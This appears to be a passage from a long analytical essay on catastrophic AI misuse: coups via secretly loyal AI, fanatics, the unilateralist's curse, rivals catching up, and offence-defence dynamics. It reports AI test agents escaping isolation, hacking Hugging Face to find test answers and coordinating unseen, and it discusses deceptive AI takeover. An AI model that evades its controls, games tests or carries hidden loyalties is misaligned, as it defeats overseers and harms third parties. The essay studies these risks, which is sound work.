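A head of state could push for military robots that obey him as commander-in-chief. If their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first, they may obey some illegal orders. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass that loyalty on to the next, until a loyal system reached the armed forces. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable systems to themselves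 and use them for strategy, persuasion and weapons development. Forethought estimates that, if AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. The plotters might not need to control a whole army, as past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

There is no good way to count these people in advance. Forethought identifies them by their position, and points out that leaders might not consider seizing power until they have a clear opportunity. A president who wants loyal AI systems in the civil service may only want to get his programme through, so a psychological test today wouldn't identify him as someone who would seize power. Two years later he could find that he no longer needs anybody's permission, and consider it for the first time.

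An actor who uses AI to seize power may also lose control of it by accident, as a careless actor might. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's report, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to take power, and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would make it much easier for it to take over. Forethought agrees that a coup using a deceptive system might succeed only until the system seized power itself. The actor is therefore less likely to succeed than if the AI were loyal, but an AI takeover may lead to human extinction.

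### Fanatics and people who want others to suffer

The essay on fanaticism defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means necessary. According to the essay, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period. It roughly estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12% of the world's population, are fanatics.

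That estimate depends mostly on surveys about support for ideological violence, and many people who tell a pollster that violence is sometimes justified would never commit any. Fanatics would also need access to a leading AI system. The essay lists only three authoritarian states as clearly governed by a fanatical ideology (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. According to the essay, it is next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI, though they could steal the technology. Past fanatics have often come to power through coups and revolutions, so a fanatic could also take over a state or company that already has the technology, though one with a sufficiently powerful AI might not need a state.

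A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that dangerous ideologies aren't confined to the fringes. The reader cites the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, where killers with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers murdered between 500,000 and 1 million people. A confident world view that its holders consider rational and benevolent can also accompany mass killing. This is uncomfortable for the careful project, whose members might well hold such a world view themselves.

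The same essay includes some evidence about the wish to make people suffer. Its research team surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. The team counted someone as worrying only if he or she gave three answers:

- agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever
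- chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
- said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever

Between 11 and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three, as did between 19 and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The team warns that the samples were not representative, that some respondents probably clicked through without thinking, and that answers to abstract questions are unreliable. The analysis also leaves out almost two-thirds of the people surveyed. But even if nine in ten of the worrying respondents in the lowest group didn't mean their answers, more than 1% of that group did. Even that small a share matters, because the scenario needs only one such person in a position to direct a powerful AI.

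Better information might not improve a fanatic's target, which is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion to aim a superintelligence at people's idealised wishes. The essay argues that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, and may see changing his mind as betrayal. An AI that took his deepest wishes seriously might therefore try to make the world match his beliefs.

Althaus and Baumann look at personality rather than belief. They call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people may be more common among business, military and political leaders than in the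 general population, because some of these traits are associated with a hunger for power and may help people get it.

The evidence about malevolent leaders is weak. Historians and journalists may notice cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and miss it in leaders who did some good. Political instability and extreme ideologies might explain atrocities better than leaders' personalities do. Research on psychopaths relies heavily on prison inmates, but the most dangerous people probably have enough self-control to stay out of prison and avoid a diagnosis. So nobody knows how common severe malevolence is among people who could end up in charge of a leading AI project.

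Malevolence and fanaticism often occur together. Most malevolent people are selfish and want to survive, so one of them might hold back if he believed his AI system would kill him. That belief might not stop a fanatic, since many fanatics are willing to die for their cause.

Very few people want everyone dead, and most of those who do aren't violent. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children. The best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity, as the essay on fanaticism recounts. Its biological attacks failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far less harm than its leader wanted. The cult had money, trained scientists and no scruples, but its technical ability fell far short of its aims, and a very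 capable AI could make up much of that difference.

### How one exception becomes likely

With enough developers, a bad launch can happen even if none of them is a fanatic or a sadist. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value independently, with some error. If the action is harmful, someone will still take it if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. A larger group is more likely to include such a member.

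In their model, the action has a true value V*, and each of N agents sees V* plus a random error. Each agent acts if the result looks positive. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly sees a positive value, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose several developers, none of them unusually reckless, are considering an objective with a true value of −1. Their estimates of its value are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive. The chance that at least one launches is about 50% with four developers and about 58% with five.

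Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same formula applies whether an actor launches a system out of malice, out of ambition or by mistake. Suppose each actor independently has a 0.5% chance per year of launching a system with a disastrous target.

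| Number of actors | Chance of at least one launch in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 20% | 36% |
| 100 | 39% | 92% | 99% |

The 0.5% is invented. The table mainly shows that a rate that sounds reassuring for one developer adds up to a worrying risk when many developers each carry it for several years. The actors don't have to be equally risky. One actor with a 20% yearly chance would be more dangerous than forty actors with a 0.5% chance each, whose combined yearly chance is about 18%.

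The assumption of independence is questionable because developers read the same papers, hire from one another and watch the same accidents. If they all made the same decision at the same time, the yearly chance of a launch would be 0.5% whether there were one developer or a hundred. The truth is probably somewhere between full independence and this. Suppose that nobody would launch in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth something changes, such as a war or a widely believed but mistaken proof of safety, and each actor has a 5% chance of launching. The average is still 0.5% per actor per year, but the shared cause lowers the yearly chance of at least one launch, and lowers it more when there are many actors. The chance falls from 39% to about 10% for a hundred actors, but only from 4.4% to 3.7% for nine.

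Actors also react to one another. An actor that hears a rival is about to launch may decide to launch first, which raises the 0.5%. A public accident could lower that figure for everyone paying attention.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning agents should be slower to act alone when others could act too. An agent can do this without contacting the others, by asking how good the action is likely to be given that everybody else has decided against it. In one version of their model, a single agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. This could restrain a careless developer that cares about the common good, but not the director, who doesn't care about it.

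*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticises the general case against acting alone and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People acting alone have presumably done a lot of good as well as harm. But a society can accept several harmful experiments for the sake of one very useful one only if it survives the harmful ones, so this record is a poor guide to launching a system that nobody could stop.

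### What people have already done with AI

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a post written before OpenAI released GPT-4, argues that people will deliberately use AI for harm well before anyone loses control of an AI, because deliberate harm requires a less powerful system. It suggests that somebody will want revenge on a former partner, terrorists will look for targets, and pranksters will try to end the world for a laugh. A commenter replies that such harms would matter more than loss of control only if they also threatened humanity's existence, and doubts that they could. In the discussion that follows, somebody imagines a person who tells every new AI to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity.

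In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a version of an open-source program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop so that they could work through a task with little supervision. The user instructed it to destroy humanity, among other goals. It searched the web for information about powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter, and did little else. The episode is now very limited evidence of what AI can do, because the models were far weaker than today's. It is better evidence that some people would choose such a goal, since someone did so within a few weeks of GPT-4's release, apparently for fun.

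A much more serious group used AI for espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes reported results it didn't have, so the attackers still had to check its output. A human operator can tolerate that unreliability in a series of limited jobs. Apart from its use of AI, the campaign was ordinary spying, and nothing suggests that its organisers wanted anything like permanent rule or mass death.

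In both cases, the offenders used a model whose developer prohibits this kind of use. This shows that people with harmful aims will use a careful developer's system if they can get access to it. Both cases are misuse in Google DeepMind's narrower sense, which excludes the director, so they don't show how often someone like him will appear.

Of these incidents, the one with the most serious implications involved no malicious person. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone directing them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around its controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research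 model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research then examined the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). In its August investigation, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored rather than in stealing the answers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which they coordinated on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised.

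On either account of their motives, the agents were pursuing something close to what OpenAI had asked for, by means it had never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody can aim these systems precisely, and their objection predicts this sort of behaviour. But they worry about systems with far more ambitious aims than these agents had.

The breach also shows that even a developer that takes safety seriously can be the careless actor. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment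 as much as of security. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

When a user told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, it produced only some threatening tweets. OpenAI's agents broke into another company after being asked to complete a security test. The 2026 agents were far more capable than ChaosGPT, and this affected the harm done much more than the instructions did. But the espionage campaign shows that people can also direct capable systems at targets they choose. Malicious users will presumably try to do the same with systems like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and those systems may still do things their users never asked for.

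## How soon another actor has an equally capable system

The careful project in the story expects to need three years to find a safe objective. Premise 2 is that somebody else will have a comparable system before then. Yudkowsky's 2022 figure was five other actors within two years of the leader. He argues that because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power become able to build a dangerous system. Elsewhere in the MIRI list he uses shorter times, with Facebook AI Research catching up with the leader and destroying the world six months later or, if somebody stops Facebook, "some eager open-source collaborative" doing it after a year.

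No existing system can destroy the world, so researchers can't directly test how soon another actor would match one that could. They can, however, count how many developers reach a given capability level soon after the first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. By 20 April 2026, at least five other developers had a model that scored as high.

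| Developer | Model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 |

Five other companies took eight and a half months to reach GPT-5's level. Alibaba's margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the count may be four. A dangerous level of capability may also cost far more to reach than GPT-5's did, which would leave fewer companies able to follow. Still, on this evidence Yudkowsky's figure of two years doesn't look alarmist.

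### How a capability spreads

The most obvious way to get a comparable system is to build one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed unusually large jumps in hacking ability in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one model family.

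Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how ideas spread between developers as researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct a rival's method from public information. Learning that something is possible can also persuade others to work on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power. But even a rival that knew exactly what to do would need a new training run, which might last three months. In practice, rivals also devote substantial resources to experiments to find out what works.

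An actor who stole a model would not have to train one. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and the software to run them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. There is less evidence about theft than about the other routes, partly because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce it. In March 2023, somebody put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta was already sharing those weights, so the leak is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a laboratory's closely guarded best system. The Hugging Face incident is slightly more informative, because OpenAI's own test agents got into parts of its research infrastructure, and a determined intelligence service would presumably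 be at least as persistent.

Some developers release their models' weights, so anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can never recall the copies. Open release makes Yudkowsky's count of five rather meaningless, because everyone with suitable hardware becomes an actor at once. Whether it happens depends on a few companies, whose positions change. Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly for open models in 2024, but Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark. The Chinese company Baidu moved in the opposite direction and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing the example of its competitor DeepSeek.

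A company that only sells access to its model can still help others catch up, because they can ask it many questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and somebody allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts for the same purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East. Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

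Distillation copies some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek trained a very small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on R1's output. The small model scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. Distillation also doesn't give a model the full range of reasoning abilities, because learning those usually requires a lot of trial and error by the model itself. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for some but not all of a tenfold shortage of computing power.

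If a project holding its system back publishes no weights and lets no outsider use the system, nobody can download it or train on its answers. The system can still be stolen for as long as the project waits, so the project has to guard it the whole time. The project also can't prevent a competitor that is only slightly behind from selling access to its own model or publishing the weights, and the director could start from that model.

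### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements concern open-weight models, because outsiders can test them freely. The usual method is to take a good open model, find the closed model it matches, and count the months between their release dates. The results vary with the tests and with what counts as a match.

Epoch AI based its May 2026 figure on daily comparisons from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't yet significantly better. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright makes the lag 50% longer.

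AISI's July 2026 study measured only hacking. Models attempted 70 short tasks, five times each, and also attacked simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

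*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from the private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. For each benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model passing a given score, say 50%, and the first open model doing so. The newest figure, dated 16 October 2026, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. It is based on a hacking index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that this index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a security flaw into a working attack.

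| Source | What it tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
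| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on the kind of question found in public benchmarks. The post therefore predicts an even longer lag on real work than on private benchmarks, though it calls this speculation. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that built Anthropic's business, which they don't think DeepSeek's R1 could do.

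It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In AISI's earlier tests, on models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so the lag on hacking had shrunk by July 2026. On Epoch's general index, it grew slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months. The LessWrong post finds that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

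Kimi K3 shows how misleading a single comparison can be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and K3 in none. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts K3 at least four and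 probably six months behind overall. The gap is fewer months than before, but he adds that each month now contains more progress.

All these figures probably understate the leader's real lead, because they are measured from a model's release and companies don't always release their best models. But they may overstate the lead over an actor who would direct an AI at harmful goals. That actor has no reason to publish its model's weights, and a closed rival can be much closer to the leader than the best open model is.

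### How fast the computing requirement falls

An actor with much less computing power than the leader can still reach the leader's present level by waiting for better methods. Suppose that improvements in algorithms and data divide the computing power needed for a given level of capability by k each year. An actor with 1/r of the leader's computing power can then train a system at the leader's present level after t years, where

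k^t = r, so t = ln r / ln k.

For an actor with a hundredth of the leader's computing power, t is ln 100 / ln k, ignoring any growth in the actor's own hardware.

Estimates of k vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates of about 2.8 (the requirement halves every eight months), about 3 and about 4. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the least computing power anyone had needed so far to reach each level of capability, then fits a line to each level's record. The median line gives 16 times a year, and a weighted average across levels gives 60. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200.

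The estimates differ partly because they count different things. An influential earlier estimate of 3 used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only the first and largest stage of training. The MIRI post includes the later stages, which have recently produced large gains. It also measures how quickly others can cheaply repeat what someone has already done, which is what matters for Premise 2. A commenter on the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, finds values of 16 to 26 reasonable for how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but thinks they overestimate catch-up progress.

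Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times for the yearly gain, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and notes that this guess might change from day to day. Published estimates for the first stage of training have error bars from about 1.1 to 300. These estimates use data from few models, often with unknown training budgets, and some trend lines fitted to a handful of points imply absurd gains of 30,000 times a year.

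The table shows how long the actor would wait at several values of k.

| k | With a tenth of the leader's computing power | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The row for 6 also applies to an actor who gets a factor of 3 from better methods and doubles its own computing power every year, because 3 times 2 is 6.

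If the careful project needs three years to prepare a safe objective, a rival with a tenth of its computing power will have an equally capable system before then at every value of k in the table. A rival with a hundredth will too, unless k is close to 3. So uncertainty about k matters less for well-funded rivals than for small ones.

The formula assumes that a small actor benefits from better methods as much as a large one, which may be wrong. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, switching to the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 at a very small scale, and by a factor of 26 at a scale thirty times larger. If most gains grow with scale like this, a small actor will wait longer than the table shows. If most gains come from better data, as Epoch AI also thinks possible,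 the wait depends on whether the actor can get that data, perhaps by distillation.

The measured lags provide a rough check on the formula. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. For a tenfold gap, the formula predicts a lag of about two years if k is 3 and about seven months if k is 60. Zhipu's recent models were four to seven months behind on hacking, so followers in this position have been catching up faster than the cautious estimates of k alone would suggest. This doesn't establish that k is 60, because Zhipu's own computing power was presumably growing and benchmarks may overstate its models' abilities.

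### Equal weights and unequal power

An actor that stole a perfect copy of the leader's system still wouldn't be as powerful as the leader. Each running copy needs chips, and few organisations have enough to run millions of copies. If the leader has a hundred times the thief's computing power, it can put a hundred copies to work on a problem for every one of the thief's. The leader also keeps improving its system, while a thief without a research team can't improve the stolen one.

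This objection also applies to an actor who trains its own system. Suppose the leader and a follower each multiply their effective computing power by six every year, through better methods and new hardware, and the leader starts with a hundred times as much. The follower reaches the leader's starting level after 2.6 years, but by then the leader has also advanced a hundredfold, so the follower stays 2.6 years behind. It could even fall further back, because, as Epoch AI notes, a company with more computing power can run more copies of the best AI on its own research. This effect is perhaps noticeable now but not decisive, though that will probably change within a few years. Export controls on chips could also widen the gap for Chinese developers in the short run.

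How reassuring this is depends on what the other actor wants. In the same example, the follower reaches every fixed level of capability 2.6 years after the leader, however far ahead the leader is by then. If some fixed level is enough for a catastrophe, a permanent lead only delays it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the example of biological weapons. If the best models become good enough to help novices make them, fast enough progress will soon let novices train such models themselves. A cult that wants to cause a pandemic doesn't need a better AI than the leader has, or millions of copies of it.

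Hacking is a smaller-scale example of how a weaker model can be sufficient. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on The Last Ones, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance, ten attempts give a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of at least one success. The simulation doesn't penalise failed attempts, but a real company might notice the first one. Attempts are also cheap and don't require a large data centre. A full-length run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

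The director, by contrast, wants to rule, so he has to overpower whoever resists him. Running a country's army, police and civil service with loyal AI systems would take a great many copies, so the shortage of computing power is an obstacle for him, and a larger one if he also wants to conquer his neighbours. The obstacle is smaller if he already heads a state that can seize data centres or a company that owns them.

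The other actor may not need a more capable system than the careful project's. Because the project has limited its system to small jobs, the actor's opponents are governments and companies with weaker AI. The project's lead protects them only if the project uses it, for example to help them prepare defences.

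## Whether others could stop a harmful AI or prevent its launch

An actor who has a comparable system and directs it at something terrible might still fail. Governments, companies and other AI systems might withstand the attack, or somebody might prevent the launch by force or threats. Premise 4, that nobody could stop or undo the result, may therefore be false.

### Why the least scrupulous owner might attack first

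In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) argues for something close to Premise 4. He assumes that developers can make AI systems do what they are told.

Herd expects the first very capable systems to follow their owners' orders rather than pursue everyone's good. The people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to other people's. An obedient system is also probably easier to build, because its owner can correct mistakes as they appear. If capabilities then grow fairly gradually, the first owner has no safe way to stop others from building similar systems. The owner would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the whole world for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and many owners wouldn't have the nerve to try.

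The number of owners grows, and each has a system that can improve itself. Eventually one of them tells his system to hide, build hidden factories and computing power, make itself more intelligent, and attack once it can win. Herd imagines the factories underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. Because the hidden system's abilities would grow exponentially, whoever starts first would probably win.

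Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players who play only once. The table shows a version with two owners, A and B. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 90 |
| A attacks | 90, 0 | 10, 10 |

A gets more by attacking, whether B holds back (90 rather than 60) or attacks (10 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both attack and each gets 10, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. In a repeated game, players can keep each other cooperative by threatening to retaliate in the next round, but there is no next round after a successful first strike.

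These payoffs describe two ruthless owners. If A would hate to win by killing people, a successful surprise attack might be worth only 40 to A. Let p be the chance that B holds back. A can then expect 60p from holding back and 40p + 10(1 − p) from attacking, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/3. A could easily trust one rival that much, but not many rivals at once. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, and a single attack would ruin A, the chance that all of them hold back is 35% with ten rivals and 31% with eleven. With eleven rivals, the chance is below 1/3, so A does better by attacking, even though A would have preferred peace.

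Herd thinks decent owners will hesitate even when these calculations favour an attack, because a good person is unlikely to begin by telling an AI to hide and build a robot army. The worst owner therefore tends to attack first and control the future. Herd notes that the world has survived a similar stand-off over nuclear weapons, but with only nine participants. He thinks a handful of governments with such AI systems could also survive for a while, though not indefinitely.

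A commenter on Herd's post pointed out an apparent contradiction. Herd had said that stopping others from building such a system is too difficult, but if a first strike can win, the first owner could use one early to stop them. If preventing new systems really is too difficult, the attacker can't do it either, and somebody will eventually displace him. Herd agrees that the same capabilities would serve for both attack and prevention, but replies that a preventive strike would be bloody and dangerous, so decent owners will put it off and the worst owner may act first.

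This reply makes the argument depend on who is willing to act rather than on what the technology allows. Herd came to doubt that the first owners would hesitate, adding two days after posting that they would probably attempt a preventive strike even if it was risky. The commenter's point about displacement also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants everyone dead, because nobody would be left to build a rival system.

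### Which weapons an attacker would need

Herd assumes that attacking is easier than defending. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, works out more exactly what this requires. He argues that people need to stop dangerous systems in advance if there is at least one weapon that meets both of these conditions:

- It is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with it is easier than defending against it, or it favours the more intelligent side over the side with more resources.
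- Somebody can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, because the only real protection against them is the threat of retaliation. They don't meet the second, because making them requires scarce uranium and a complicated, expensive process, which has allowed governments to limit them to about nine countries.

Tyre illustrates the advantage of intelligence with two AI systems that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent system needs to compensate. In the scenario considered here, the other actor has an intelligence advantage only while the careful project keeps its own, equally capable system out of the conflict.

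Tyre thinks some weapon will probably meet both conditions, because the attacker chooses how to attack. If defenders would win nine kinds of conflict and lose the tenth, the attacker will choose the tenth. Even if defenders are ahead in all ten, the next generation of AI could produce new weapons within months.

A reader objected that attackers in ordinary wars also choose how to attack, and often lose anyway. Russia chose how to attack Ukraine but failed to conquer it. German submarines severely damaged Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Tyre isn't sure how to respond, but he suggests that Russia wanted to take Ukraine rather than annihilate it, and that its nuclear weapons would have been enough to annihilate it. The history of failed invasions is therefore some comfort against the director, who wants to rule a country, but much less against someone who only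 wants to destroy one.

Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* As Herd summarises it, Byrnes focuses on misaligned systems that attack early and without restraint, before people have secured society and its computer networks. His main concern is that such a system would set off a full nuclear war. In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd calls nuclear weapons "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head". An attacker who can trick governments into using them doesn't have to invent or build anything. Protection against this kind of attack would have to include the people and systems that control nuclear weapons, and be in place beforehand.

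Herd finds Byrnes's scenario less likely than his own because he expects AI systems to follow instructions. Byrnes's scenario might also give defenders more warning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a misaligned system might attack even with a low chance of success if it expects its developer to shut it down. Such an attack would probably fail and alarm everyone. An actor directing an AI at harmful goals, by contrast, can wait until the chances of success are good.

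In a 2019 paper, Bostrom proposed the more general "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly lead to the devastation of civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been good or mixed so far, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For instance, physicists might have found a way to make nuclear weapons in a kitchen from common materials. Some people would have used them, and no police force could have watched every kitchen. Bostrom thought that a world able to survive such a discovery might need extremely intrusive surveillance and much stronger global government.

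### More computing power for the defenders

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, rejects Bostrom's hypothesis and argues that humanity could survive even a superintelligence that somebody had told to do as much harm as possible. The damage it could do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. North Korea, for example, has more than 50 nuclear bombs. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor country that others have largely managed to contain.

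Barak roughly measures intelligence by computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, so he expects order to survive as long as defenders have a large enough advantage. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack grows faster than its size, so that killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. If the defenders' systems are ahead, those systems should discover dangerous technologies first, giving people time to prepare. Barak adds that governments quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they may be better at prevention than Bostrom assumed.

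The advantage defenders need depends on the kind of attack. If they have a hundred times the attacker's computing power but use only 5% of it for defence, they have five units of defensive computing power for each unit the attacker has. This is enough if stopping one unit of attack takes three units of defence, but not if it takes ten. Barak accepts that the required ratio could change, and he wants a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to go to safety at all times.

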